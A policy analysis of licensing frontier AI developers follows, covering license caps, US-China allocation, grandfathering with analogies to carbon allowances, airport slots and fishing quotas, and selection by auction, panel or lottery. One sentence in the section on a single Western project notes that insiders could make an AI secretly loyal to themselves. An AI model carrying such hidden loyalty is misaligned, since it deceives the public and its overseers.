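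Fudenberg and Koh find that information helps firms stop, whereas Armstrong and colleagues find that it makes the race more dangerous, but they are describing different information. A firm can stop more safely if it knows that a rival has stopped, but it has a reason to cut corners if it knows that a rival is close behind. A licensing authority should therefore tell every license holder quickly whether the others are obeying the limits, and be more careful about sharing details of their progress.

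Issuing only a few licenses doesn't guarantee that developers will show restraint. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress but built up a private risk, with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The paper attributes unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behavior, fear of falling behind and appetite for risk. The results suggest that a cap of two licenses would leave much of the pressure to develop unsafely in place, but the experiment studied individuals in a two-player game, so it can't show how companies behave or what a sixth developer would change.

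### One project or several

A cap of one license would remove competition between licensed developers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) examines whether Western countries should merge their efforts into one project, looking at racing, information security and the concentration of power.

A single project would have no Western competitors to race against, although teams inside it might still compete. Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could also reduce racing somewhat if there were several projects. They also think competition can improve safety, because developers examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. But four of the leading American developers have recently weakened or dropped their pledges to pause if a model becomes too dangerous.

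The effect of a single project on the race with China is less clear. Pooling all Western chips could increase the American lead, which would give the United States more time to slow down later. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan. A single project could also be bureaucratic and less inventive. And if the government had justified it as a way to beat China, pausing it at a critical moment would be politically difficult.

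A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them. It would also be a more attractive target, and a very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. However, if there were several projects, thieves would need to break into only the weakest. If each of six developers had an independent 5% chance per year of losing its model weights, the chance that at least one did would be 26%. A single project would be at greater risk than the six combined only if its own yearly chance were higher than that, or about five times that of each developer.

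Hadshar and Davidson's strongest argument against a single project is that it would concentrate power. No competitor would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and nothing would force the project to offer its best models to the public. Insiders could also more easily make the AI secretly loyal to themselves. The project could have checks and balances, but its leaders could drop them later, whereas a company that ignores its competitors loses business. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger is probably harmful on balance because of this concentration of power, but they are very unsure.

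*AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against a single project, concedes that coordinating on high safety standards may be harder with several developers. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill writes that he would accept a single project if several governments had a say in it.

These arguments are about the choice between one project and several, so they support a second or third license much more than a tenth. If N developers are equally capable, each has 1/N of the world's frontier capability. A second license reduces the largest share by 50 percentage points, a third by 17 and a sixth by only three. The benefit of mutual checking also shrinks with each license. If each developer has an even chance of missing a flaw in a common safety technique, three independent developers will all miss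 it 12.5% of the time and six will miss it 1.6% of the time. Each extra license also adds close to one percentage point to the yearly accident risk if accidents are independent. Nobody can measure concentration of power and accident risk on the same scale, but the benefit of another license shrinks quickly while the risk it adds hardly changes, which favors a small number of licenses greater than one.

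### Political minimums and national caps

The United States and China would each insist on at least one license, since neither would close its own frontier developers while the other's kept working. The political minimum is therefore two, unless the two countries shared a project. But one license each would create a national monopoly in both countries, and the objections to a single Western project would apply inside each. A second license for each country, for a total of four, would restore some domestic competition and let each regulator compare two developers.

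The two countries may not accept equal numbers of licenses. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China and more developers that meet the criteria, so it could ask for more licenses. China would probably treat a smaller number as permanent second place. A compromise is possible because a license covers a developer of any size, so equal numbers would not require the United States to give up its advantage in chips.

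A global cap fixes the total number of licenses, so countries have to negotiate how to divide them, and each license one country gains is one that another can't have. A per-country cap avoids that negotiation, and a national regulator can enforce it alone. But the total grows as more countries join. With two licenses per country, the limit would be four if only the United States and China were members and 20 if there were ten members. If each developer had an independent 1% risk of an accident each year, the yearly risk of at least one accident would rise from 3.9% to 18%.

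At first, not all the licenses would be used, because few countries have a developer that could qualify. But companies that had failed to get a license at home would have a reason to move their headquarters or set up a subsidiary in a country with an unused one. The scheme would also have to specify whether the European Union counts as one member or 27.

The authority could combine a global total with a national maximum, such as six licenses worldwide and no more than three per country. The total limits the accident risk, and the maximum stops one country from taking every license. To prevent companies from choosing a country because it has licenses available, the authority should treat a subsidiary and its parent as one company and count the license toward the maximum of the country that sponsors the parent. Google DeepMind would then use an American license, even though it is based in London.

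### Raising, lowering or ending the cap

A cap on licenses that makes sense now may be too strict once developers know how to build safer models. Finke (2026) considers much the same problem in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, which discusses when states should relax a treaty that limits training compute. He judges possible conditions for relaxing it by four criteria, which he ranks in this order: how accurately they track the danger, how much sovereignty they preserve, how easily states can verify them, and whether they have worked in earlier treaties.

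| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the limit is permanent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
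| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| States agree on the conditions later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

Progress in safety and preparedness gets the best grade for accuracy, but experts don't yet agree on how much is enough. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization proposes the conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the states can't agree on them by then, they can extend the treaty by two years or end it. A state could withdraw with four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data center took roughly that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one.

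A licensing system is most vulnerable when talks fail. Under Finke's plan, the states must agree to extend the treaty, so a government could end the cap by refusing. If the cap instead stayed in force until everyone agreed to change it, the countries with licenses could keep the others out indefinitely. A middle course would be to let the cap continue unless a large majority, including both the United States and China, voted to change it.

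License holders would have a commercial interest in keeping the cap, so they should have no vote on it. Finke warns that some actors may spend money to keep restrictions in place even after AI has become safe, and that someone could provoke incidents to prevent a limit from being relaxed. A rule that raised the cap after several quiet years would also give those who wanted more licenses a reason to hide incidents.

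Ideally the cap would depend on the measured risk. If the authority could show that the yearly risk per developer had fallen from 1% to 0.5%, it could double the number of licenses from six to 12 and keep the total risk just under 6%. Nobody can measure the risk that precisely today, but inspections and safety tests could show whether it is rising or falling.

The authority may also need to lower the cap, which is harder because a developer loses its license. If licenses last five years, the authority can let one expire without replacing it, but if they are permanent, it has to revoke the license of a developer that may have done nothing wrong. Licenses should therefore have fixed terms, and the authority should start with fewer than it eventually expects to issue.

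### The six-license case

Six is a useful number of licenses for testing different allocation methods, although no evidence favors it over other numbers. It is enough to give the United States and China two each and leave two to bargain over, but few enough that some qualified developers could miss out.

Based on the evidence from 2026, only American companies would meet the moderate criteria, and there would be enough licenses for all of them. China would receive no licenses and would have no reason to join.

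The six-license case assumes that both countries join and that ten developers qualify, so the authority must refuse four of them. The American applicants are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the Chinese applicants are Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance.

| American licenses | Chinese licenses | Ways to choose the companies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 50 |
| 3 | 3 | 100 |
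| 2 | 4 | 50 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |

Neither country can take all six licenses, because each has only five applicants. Every full allocation therefore meets the political minimum of one license each without a special rule. If the authority also wanted at least two developers in each country, it would have to rule out the top and bottom rows. A national maximum of three would leave only the equal split.

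The possible distributions change if fewer applicants qualify. If Meta and xAI failed the qualifying tests, the United States would have only three applicants left and could get at most three licenses. If only two Chinese developers passed, China could get at most two, and the United States would be certain of at least four. Each government would therefore gain by having the other's applicants disqualified, so neither should control the tests.

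All ten developers are from the United States or China. Mistral could join them if it met the moderate criteria with France as its sponsor. Otherwise, a third country could get a license only if the authority set one aside or several states held one together. Setting aside one of the six licenses would leave five, which the United States and China couldn't divide equally, while setting aside two would leave them two each.

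## Giving licenses to existing developers

If ten developers qualify for six licenses, an authority could favor those that entered the field first. This is grandfathering, which means granting a right to those already engaged in an activity at a set date. Governments have used it to allocate carbon allowances, airport slots and fishing quotas.

A grandfathering rule involves three choices. The first is the cut-off date for counting as an existing developer. (The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty set a similar cut-off for states at the start of 1967.) The second is how to measure past activity, such as by computing power used or models released, which determines how strong each developer's claim is. The third is whether the right is permanent or ends after a fixed period.

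Grandfathering, like any other way of choosing among applicants, should not replace the entry criteria. Exempting existing developers would mean not applying those criteria to the companies with the most capable models.

### Investment, bargaining power and skill

Existing developers' past investment may justify time to adjust, or some compensation, but not a permanent right to a license. They built data centers and trained models when nobody needed a license, so refusing them one later may seem unfair. However, Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) recounts that in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities." Developers that invested after that knew licensing was possible. A developer without a license could also keep selling its existing models and rent its data centers to license holders.

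Incumbents may also be able to block a treaty that leaves them out. Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen (2006), in *CO2 cost pass through and windfall profits in the power sector*, write that a main purpose of free carbon allowances was to win the support of large emitters. The philosopher Luc Bovens (2011), in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, compares such concessions to negotiating with the Mafia, because nobody thinks they are fair but they are better than the alternative. In AI, only the United States and China can block a treaty, and companies can do so only by persuading their governments. The argument therefore supports giving each of these countries some licenses, but each government could still allocate them among its own companies without favoring existing developers.

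The third argument is that incumbents have the relevant skill. But the entry criteria already test for skill, and a newcomer that passes has shown it has enough. Skilled people also change employers, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. A long record could still reveal something a test can't, such as how a company behaves under commercial pressure. The incumbents' record on this is mixed, since four have weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

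### Whether first use creates a claim

Bovens makes a moral argument for grandfathering emission rights, based on John Locke's account of how common land becomes private property. People may fence off part of a commons if they leave "enough and as good" for others and take no more than they can use. At some point, further fencing would make others worse off, so no one may fence off more. The people already farming keep their plots, even though some are larger than others.

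Bovens applies this to the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. The first factories did no noticeable harm to the climate, and their owners invested on that basis. Industrial countries had therefore acquired some claim to continue emitting by the time further emissions became harmful. Nobody can fence off a piece of the atmosphere, so the claim takes the form of a quota.

Bovens tests the idea on a lake where people have kept boats since 1800. By 1960 the lake is nearly full, so each owner gets a license for a boat of its present size, and newcomers have to buy a license from an owner. He thinks this is reasonable, but that it would be wrong to fix emission rights permanently in the same way, because a person without a boat license misses out on a hobby, while a country without emission rights may stay poor. He would weigh past investment against the need to lift poor countries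 above subsistence and leave them room to develop, the duty to pay for harmful emissions after the cut-off point, and the need to reduce waste. Rights would start out unequal and gradually converge.

Not all philosophers accept this argument. Schuessler (2017), in *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering*, argues that Bovens's Lockean justification fails.

For frontier AI, the nearest equivalent to the atmosphere's capacity is the amount of catastrophic risk the world will accept. Early language models used very little of it, so their developers may have left enough for others. But the boat owners received licenses only for boats of the same size. By that standard, a developer that trained a harmless model in 2020 has a claim to keep training similarly harmless models, which wouldn't require a frontier license. Incumbents would be asking to train much more dangerous ones.

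Incumbents also helped create the risk that licensing is meant to control. In Bovens's scheme, emissions after the cut-off point create a duty to pay. By the same reasoning, incumbents would owe payment for dangerous models they had already trained. How much outsiders lose depends on their access to frontier models. A country that can use them on fair terms is more like the person without a boat, while a country cut off from them is more like one that cannot industrialize.

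Bovens also discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of a desert in which every well but one runs dry. Nozick thought the owner could not charge whatever he liked if his well had survived by luck, though perhaps he could if it had survived through his care. License holders would resemble the lucky owner, since the cap would have removed their competitors.

### Racing to qualify

If companies know the cut-off date, they have a reason to train a frontier model before it arrives. Suppose a license would be worth $10 billion to a company, and the company sees a 30% chance that the treaty will take effect. It could then justify spending up to $3 billion on a training run that secured the license, even if the model were useless. Sijm and colleagues describe a similar incentive in the power industry, where companies that expected future allowances to depend on current output had a reason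 to produce more.

Setting the cut-off date in the past avoids a race to train models that qualify for a license. But governments may spend years negotiating the date, and companies could race in the meantime. Governments could prevent this by agreeing on the first day of talks that training after that day won't count, whatever cut-off date they eventually choose.

### Free carbon allowances

Grandfathering can also give incumbents a large windfall, as it did in the EU's emissions trading system. From 2005 to 2007, the system issued more than 2.2 billion allowances a year, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide. Almost all were free, and about 60% went to power companies.

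Sijm and colleagues explain that the companies profited by charging customers for allowances they had received for free. A company that uses an allowance gives up the chance to sell it, so it adds the allowance's market price to the price of its electricity. A typical coal plant emits 0.85 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so at €20 a tonne it would add €17 to the price of each megawatt-hour. A company with free allowances would keep that €17. The researchers estimated that companies in Germany and the Netherlands passed on between 60% and 100% of the cost of allowances.

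In their model, power companies in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands received free allowances worth €5.3 billion to €7.7 billion a year, far more than was needed to compensate them. In the most competitive scenario, the companies that would have lost money by buying all their allowances would have lost about €250 million in total, while the industry received free allowances worth €7.7 billion, 31 times as much. In a scenario where large companies used their market power, the losses were €2.2 billion and the free allowances were worth €5.3 billion.

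The windfalls continued after 2007. Point Carbon (2008) estimated that power companies would gain €14 billion to €34 billion in Germany and €6 billion to €15 billion in the UK during the system's second phase. It attributed these gains to the political decision to give allowances away, not to misconduct by the companies. Bruegel cites an estimate that manufacturers in 15 industrial sectors also gained €26 billion to €46 billion between 2008 and 2019. Since 2013, power plants have usually had to buy their allowances, according to the European Commission.

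A cap on AI licenses could create a similar windfall, because license holders would have fewer competitors and could charge more. If the authority wants to compensate incumbents, it should estimate what each would lose without a license, since the license could be worth many times that.

### Airport slots

Airlines at Heathrow and other crowded British airports need slots, which are rights to land or take off at particular times. An airline that uses at least 80% of its slots in one season keeps them for the same season the next year. To keep the slots for a daily flight in the 30-week summer season, an airline must operate at least 168 of the 210 flights.

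The use-it-or-lose-it rule for airport slots gives airlines a reason to run empty "ghost flights" when demand collapses. The UK relaxed it during the Covid-19 pandemic and again in June 2026 because of the conflict in the Middle East. *Airport slot alleviation returns* (Challinor, 2026) explains that airlines could hand back up to 10% of their slots for two seasons without losing their rights, and that the High Court rejected a challenge from Gatwick Airport. The usual target for slot use stayed at 80%, according to guidance from the UK's slot coordinator, ACL (2026). A similar rule would be more dangerous for AI, because a developer might begin a risky training run just to keep its license.

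Airlines can keep slots indefinitely and sell them to each other, so the slots have become valuable. In 2016, Oman Air paid $75 million for a pair at Heathrow, the highest price publicly reported, according to AviTrader. Corporate Travel Community reports that Air New Zealand sold its daily pair for NZ$42 million.

Grant Thornton's *Slot Transaction Analysis to Estimate Economic Profit at Heathrow Airport* (2026), a report for the UK's aviation regulator, converts the prices paid for slots into the yearly excess profit that would justify them. For Oman Air's slots, this gives about $12 million a year over ten years at a 10% rate of return, or $6.4 million over 30 years at 7.5%. Across the eight sales in the report, the median excess profit was 6% to 12% of an economy fare, depending on the period and rate of return. Grant Thornton warns that the sample is small and that leaving out business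 fares makes these percentages too high.

International Airlines Group (2026), which owns British Airways, denies that high slot prices prove that airlines make high profits. It points out that English farmland is also expensive, although farmers earn little from it. Both sides could be right, because an airline that buys a slot at full value may earn only a normal return, while the windfall goes to the earlier holder that received the slot for free. This makes reform harder, since abolishing slot rights would hurt airlines that had paid for them.

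In 2024, the UK's competition authority said that historic rights had entrenched incumbents at major airports, and that airlines did not pay for the economic value of their slots (Air101, 2024). Trading at least moves slots to new uses. Seven of the eight sales that Grant Thornton studied led to new long-haul routes, mostly in place of short European ones. An AI authority could not let developers trade licenses as freely, because every buyer would have to pass the safety tests.

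### Iceland's fishing quotas

Later entrants may also challenge grandfathering as discrimination. Iceland's quota system, which began in 1984, gave fishing rights to boats according to their catches in the early 1980s. Two fishermen without quotas of their own fished anyway, and the Icelandic courts convicted them. They took their case to the UN Human Rights Committee, which found in *Haraldsson v. Iceland* (2007) that the system discriminated against them.

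The UN Human Rights Committee accepted that favoring existing fishers might have been reasonable as a temporary measure. But a 1990 law had made the preference permanent, and owners who no longer used their quotas could sell or lease them instead of returning them to the state. *Follow up of the Human Rights Committee on Individual Communications* (2008) records that the committee recommended compensation for the two men and a review of the system.

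By then, the system was hard to undo. Inter Press Service quoted a warning that the system would be "in chaos" if Iceland's Supreme Court reopened the case and acquitted the men. The court had ruled against the system in 1998 and for it in 2000. Gylfason, in *From Natural Resources to Human Rights*, thinks the trouble arose mainly because Iceland ignored advice, first published in 1975, to charge for fishing rights.

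The case would not bind an AI licensing authority, because it concerned individuals' access to a publicly owned resource and the committee's findings do not have the force of a court judgment. The committee's distinction between a temporary preference and a permanent one is still useful, because a rejected developer could make the same complaint.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains enough influence over its regulator to turn the rules to its own advantage. Tom Wheeler sees this danger in AI licensing and calls an AI license a means of "incumbent enrichment." He chaired the US Federal Communications Commission, which oversaw more than three million radio licenses, from 2013 to 2017. In his experience, licenses gave companies economic power, which they turned into political power. He writes for Brookings that broadcasters were supposed to provide diverse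 voices and fair coverage in return for their licenses, but that the industry got these duties weakened or removed.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a similar case in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They regard the lobbying for licenses as a form of capture and expect license holders to dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders. They also warn that if thousands of applications relied on a few companies' models, a flaw in one model would affect them all.

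Supporters of licensing reply that a high threshold would affect only the largest developers. A start-up that builds a product on an existing model would never need a frontier license. This is a good answer to the complaint that licensing would burden small businesses with paperwork, but it doesn't help a company that is about to cross the threshold and challenge the incumbents.

More such challengers could appear over time. Kapoor and Narayanan note that training an image-recognition system to the same standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. If frontier training costs fell at that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $23 million in seven years. Many more companies could then afford to train one, but a permanent list of incumbents would keep them out. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude instead that governments would eventually be unable to police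 so many developers.

Wheeler's criticism applies to any licensing system, but grandfathering makes capture more likely. The companies that would benefit are already known, so they can lobby for a cutoff date and a qualifying measure that favor them before the licensing authority exists.

### Six licenses under two cut-off dates

In the six-license case, a cut-off at the end of 2022 would come before the licensing proposals of 2023, so no developer could have raced to meet it. It would exclude xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot, all founded in 2023. A cut-off at the end of 2026 would include all ten applicants.

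| Cut-off date | Measure of past activity | Developers with a claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | Had trained a large model | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and at most Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance | Up to seven claims for six licenses |
| End of 2022 | Had released a large model | As above, without Anthropic | At most three American and three Chinese licenses |
| End of 2026 | Had trained a large model | All ten | Four developers too many |
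| End of 2026 | Used the most computing power | The six largest users | Probably five American licenses and one Chinese |

How a regulator defines an existing developer matters as much as the cut-off date. Anthropic did not release its first Claude model until March 2023, so a rule that required a model release before then would exclude the developer with the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. It would also reward companies for releasing models sooner, which a safety regulator has little reason to do.

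With the later date, grandfathering does not solve the rationing problem, because every applicant is an existing developer. The authority would need to rank them, and ranking by computing power would favor the American companies. China would probably reject a five-to-one split of the licenses. If the authority limited each country to three licenses, the ranking would decide only which companies in each country received them.

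Neither cutoff date would allocate licenses based on safety. The earlier one would exclude DeepSeek no matter how much its safety practices improved, and the later one would favor the companies that had bought the most chips.

### Expiry, payment and provisional status

An expiry date limits both the windfall to existing developers and how long newcomers are shut out. Suppose a license brings in $1 billion a year in extra profit and future profits are discounted at 10% a year. A permanent license is then worth $10 billion today, while a five-year license is worth $3.8 billion. But an expiry date has this effect only if renewal is uncertain. Airport slots formally last a season, yet airlines treat them as permanent because renewal is automatic. Research for the UK's Department for Transport on an expanded Heathrow included a trial of time-limited slot rights. AI developers should have to compete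 with newcomers when their licenses expire, and those that leave the industry should return their licenses instead of selling them.

Charging for licenses would recover part of the windfall for the public. The EU's emissions trading system had raised €265.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to ICAP's *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*. The price would be hard to set because the companies know better than the authority what a license is worth. An auction would reveal more about its value, but would also open the licenses to other bidders. A yearly fee would be better than a single payment, because a company that had paid billions in advance would have a strong case for compensation if it lost its license. A yearly fee would also discourage companies from keeping licenses they don't use, without forcing them to train anything. But it would not help newcomers while all six licenses are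 taken, and a developer short of cash might cut safety spending to pay it.

Provisional status would let incumbents keep operating for, say, 18 months while the authority tested them and all other applicants against the same criteria. This would avoid shutting down every frontier developer on the day the treaty took effect, without giving incumbents a lasting right. The permission should end automatically, even if the authority is late, or incumbents would gain from delaying the tests. It should also follow the rule from Bovens's lake example and cover only models no more capable than those the developer already has. Otherwise, a developer that expected to be refused would have a strong incentive to complete its most dangerous training run before the 18 months were up.

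## Auctions, comparative selection and lotteries

An authority that gives existing developers no lasting preference needs an open way to choose among qualified applicants. In the six-license case, it must pick six of ten developers. Radio regulators have tried four methods: auctions, comparative selection by a panel, lotteries, and first come, first served.

| Method | What it selects for | How applicants game it | What it costs |
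|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | High expected profit and access to capital | They agree not to compete, or bid high and then default | Little to run, but winners may pay billions |
| Comparative selection | The best application in the panel's judgment | They promise too much or lobby over the criteria | Long applications, expert reviewers and often lawsuits |
| Lottery | Luck | They enter many times under different names | Little per entry, but entries can multiply |
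| First come, first served | Speed | They file early with an unfinished plan | Very little |

European regulators have used first come, first served for some fixed radio links, according to CEPT's *ECC REPORT 65*. The method works well while there are enough licenses for everyone. If ten developers applied for six frontier licenses, it would put a developer that took another month to fix its security at a disadvantage. An authority could still use it to allocate any licenses left over after the main selection.

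### Britain's auction of 2000

In 2000, Britain auctioned five licenses for third-generation (3G) mobile networks. Four companies already ran mobile networks there. In *The Biggest Auction Ever*, Binmore and Klemperer (2001) explain the design, which they developed as leaders of the government's team of economists. They worried mainly that newcomers would not bother to bid against the incumbents. When engineers thought there was room for only four licenses, the economists planned to finish with sealed bids, so that an incumbent couldn't top every offer a newcomer made. A fifth license guaranteed that at least one newcomer would win, so they switched to open bidding. The government also reserved the largest license for a newcomer.

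Bidding was open on all five licenses at once. To stay in, a company had to hold the top bid on one license or raise the bid on another by at least a set percentage, which fell from 5% to 1.5% during the auction. Each company had a few waivers that let it sit out a round. Everyone saw all the bids after each round, nobody could withdraw a top bid, and no company could win more than one license. The auction ended when only five bidders remained.

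Thirteen companies took part in the UK's 3G spectrum auction, and the bidding lasted 150 rounds over seven weeks. The auction raised £22.5 billion. The government's advisers had expected between £1 billion and £3 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *The Auction of Radio Spectrum for the Third Generation of Mobile Telephones* (2001).

| License | Winner | Price | Price per megahertz |
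|---|---|---|---|
| A, reserved for a newcomer | TIW | £4.4 billion | £292 million |
| B | Vodafone | £6.0 billion | £398 million |
| C | BT | £4.0 billion | £403 million |
| D | One2One | £4.0 billion | £400 million |
| E | Orange | £4.1 billion | £409 million |

The National Audit Office reported that the auction cost £8.1 million to run, less than 0.04% of what it raised. Bidders only had to put down a deposit and did not submit business plans. A frontier AI auction could not be that simple, because the authority would first have to test every bidder.

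The price owed a lot to a stock market boom and to the number of bidders. Klemperer (2001) points out in *How (Not) to Run Auctions* that licenses of similar value raised only 20 euros per person in Switzerland, compared with 650 in Britain. He blames designs that made collusion easy and failed to attract newcomers. The Netherlands had five incumbents and offered five licenses, and the only independent newcomer soon dropped out. An AI auction would have the same weakness if few developers qualified. If six developers qualified for six licenses, each could win one at the reserve price, the lowest the authority would accept.

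### Sweden's panel

Of 25 national 3G allocations listed by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, 13 were auctions, nine were comparative selections and three were hybrids. Sweden chose comparative selection. According to Ericsson's *Historic highs*, the argument against an auction was that Swedish law did not let license fees exceed the regulator's administrative costs.

Ten applicants competed for four licenses. According to the ITU's case study, the regulator, PTS, first checked whether each could finance and build its network. Five failed this check, including Telia, the country's dominant operator. Telia planned 4,100 base stations, while a rival, HI3G, planned 20,184, and PTS concluded that much of Telia's network would be too slow for video calls. The state still owned 70% of Telia, according to The Irish Times' *`Surprise' as Telia misses out on award of licence*, so at least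 in this case the regulator did not favor the national champion.

PTS then gave the five remaining applicants points for the number of people and the area they promised to cover. Four promised to reach practically everyone by the end of 2003 and received the maximum of 3,977 points. Telenordia promised 98% of the population, received 3,940 points and lost by less than 1%. If Telenordia had also received the maximum, five applicants would have tied for four licenses. Three of the losers went to court, which upheld the decision in June 2001 but said that the way PTS compared coverage maps seemed "unscientific."

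Applicants could calculate their own scores, so they knew how many points each promise would earn. One of the winners, Orange, later dropped its plans for a Swedish 3G network and in January 2004 agreed to sell its license to a company owned jointly by Telia's successor and Tele2, according to RCR Wireless' *Swedish 3G license holder takes on second license* (2004). That company already had a license, so Telia, which PTS had rejected, would through its successor share in two of the four. A panel awarding AI licenses should therefore score what it can inspect when it decides, such as how well a developer protects its model weights. Any promise that earns points should become a license condition with a penalty, although PTS did write the promises into the licenses, and a fine does little to deter a company that has decided to leave.

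### American hearings and lotteries

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began awarding cellular licenses through comparative hearings in the early 1980s. Gregson's *Cellular licenses* reports that one company submitted 240 cartons of binders and that taking part could cost an applicant several hundred thousand dollars. People involved recalled markets where the decision depended on a single cell site.

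In 1984, the FCC switched to lotteries for all but the 30 largest markets. It had received more than 550 applications for markets 61 to 90, but received more than 5,100 for markets 91 to 120, where applicants knew in advance that it would use a lottery. The last round of urban markets attracted more than 37,000. "Application mills" copied the same paperwork for thousands of clients, and groups of applicants agreed to share the license if any of them won. In one case, a firm prepared thousands of rural applications linked to such agreements. A judge dismissed some of them as part of "a massive scam," but the FCC later granted 19, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC GRANTS RSA PERMITS ONCE CALLED LOTTERY SCAM*.

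The lottery winners included a plumber and a welder who had no intention of building a phone network. They sold their licenses to companies that did intend to build one, so the industry still paid a market price, but the money went to the winners instead of the public.

The FCC later calculated that hearings had taken an average of 720 days, lotteries 412 and auctions 233. These averages cover different licenses and different years, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

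A lottery for frontier AI licenses would be open only to developers that had passed the safety tests, which would keep out applicants from outside the field. But a company could still try to enter twice. If ten applicants entered for six licenses, each would have a 60% chance of winning one. If one company split itself into two applicants, making 11 entries, its chance of winning at least one license would rise to 82%. To prevent this, the authority would have to treat companies under common ownership as one applicant.

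A lottery would also leave the split between the United States and China to chance. If each country had five applicants in a single draw for six licenses, each would get three about 48% of the time. A four-to-two split would be equally likely, and the remaining 5% of draws would split five to one. Neither government is likely to accept that uncertainty. Separate draws for three licenses in each country would fix the split, but a developer that had barely passed the safety tests would still have the same chance as the best one.

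### Would an auction work for AI?

An auction's openness would be especially valuable to an international authority. A Chinese company that lost on a panel's judgment would suspect American influence, and an American company would suspect Chinese influence. A company that lost an auction could see the winning bids. Several losing bidders in Britain's auction complimented the government on the process. An auction would also raise money, which the authority could share with states that have no frontier developer.

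A high bid is poor evidence that a developer should have a license. Binmore and Klemperer wanted licenses to go to the companies with the best business plans, and expected those companies to bid the most. That makes sense if what is profitable for the company is also good for the public. *A Welfare Analysis of Spectrum Allocation Policies* points out that rules favoring monopoly raise the value of a license but make society worse off. A bidder that expected to dominate the AI market could likewise outbid one that expected to share it.

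An auction could also favor carelessness. Suppose two developers each expect a license to bring in $10 billion before safety costs. One plans to spend $3 billion on safety and can bid up to $7 billion. The other plans to spend $1 billion and can bid up to $9 billion, so it wins. The harm from a catastrophe barely affects either bid, because a bankrupt company can't pay for it. License conditions that required both to spend $3 billion would remove this advantage, but only if inspectors could enforce them. Otherwise, a developer that expected to evade the rules would still bid more than one that planned to obey.

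It is less clear that a large payment would reduce safety spending. Binmore and Klemperer argue that a lump sum doesn't raise phone prices, since a company charges whatever earns the most profit regardless of what it paid. By the same logic, a developer would cut safety spending whenever doing so was profitable, regardless of what it paid for its license. But they concede that the fee makes companies poorer, and perhaps more willing to risk illegal collusion if they couldn't afford the fine. A developer deep in debt might take similar risks with a dangerous training run.

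The debts of Europe's big mobile groups roughly doubled or tripled in 2000, although licenses made up only a third of BT's £27.9 billion debt. The National Audit Office found no strong evidence that the auction would harm the wider economic benefits of 3G. But Vodafone and Hutchison, which had acquired license A, both told the auditors that the high price gave them an added reason to launch services quickly. This is more worrying for AI, because a safety authority, unlike the British government, would not want speed. The evidence is only two companies' accounts of themselves, but it suggests that a large payment could make a developer hurry.

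Bidding on a yearly fee instead of a lump sum would reduce that pressure. Winners who pay in installments may default if business disappoints, as some winners of American spectrum auctions did, but this common objection matters less for AI because the authority doesn't need anyone to build a frontier model and could take the license back. Bidding on a share of revenue would be riskier. In an American experiment with oil leases, speculators offered such high royalties that most of the fields stayed undeveloped.

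Most states could not take part in an auction. The cheapest British license cost £4 billion, and a state without a frontier developer would have no company to bid for even if it had the money. Governments with developers could also prevent competition. If China could have at most three licenses and had five applicants, its government could tell two of them to withdraw, and the other three would pay only the reserve price. An auction would therefore work better within a country, once its government had received its share of the licenses and wanted to divide them among its companies.

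### A scored selection for six licenses

A panel could reward safety directly, which an auction can't do. Suppose all ten applicants have passed the entry criteria, and the panel scores each from 0 to 100 on safety practices (50% of the total), security of model weights (30%) and access, meaning the terms on which other countries may use its models (20%). The scores below are invented, and the letters do not stand for particular companies.

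| Applicant | Country | Safety | Security | Access | Total at 50/30/20 | Total at 40/30/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | United States | 90 | 80 | 50 | 79 | 75 |
| B | United States | 80 | 80 | 60 | 76 | 74 |
| C | United States | 80 | 70 | 60 | 73 | 71 |
| D | China | 80 | 60 | 70 | 72 | 71 |
| E | China | 70 | 60 | 80 | 69 | 70 |
| F | United States | 80 | 70 | 30 | 67 | 62 |
| G | China | 60 | 60 | 90 | 66 | 69 |
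| H | China | 70 | 50 | 60 | 62 | 61 |
| I | United States | 60 | 60 | 50 | 58 | 57 |
| J | China | 50 | 50 | 70 | 54 | 56 |

With the original weights, A to F win, which gives the United States four licenses and China two. If ten percentage points move from safety to access, G replaces F and each country gets three. Moving two points is enough, since F then scores 66.0 and G 66.6. If the ten points move to security instead, F and G tie at 66.

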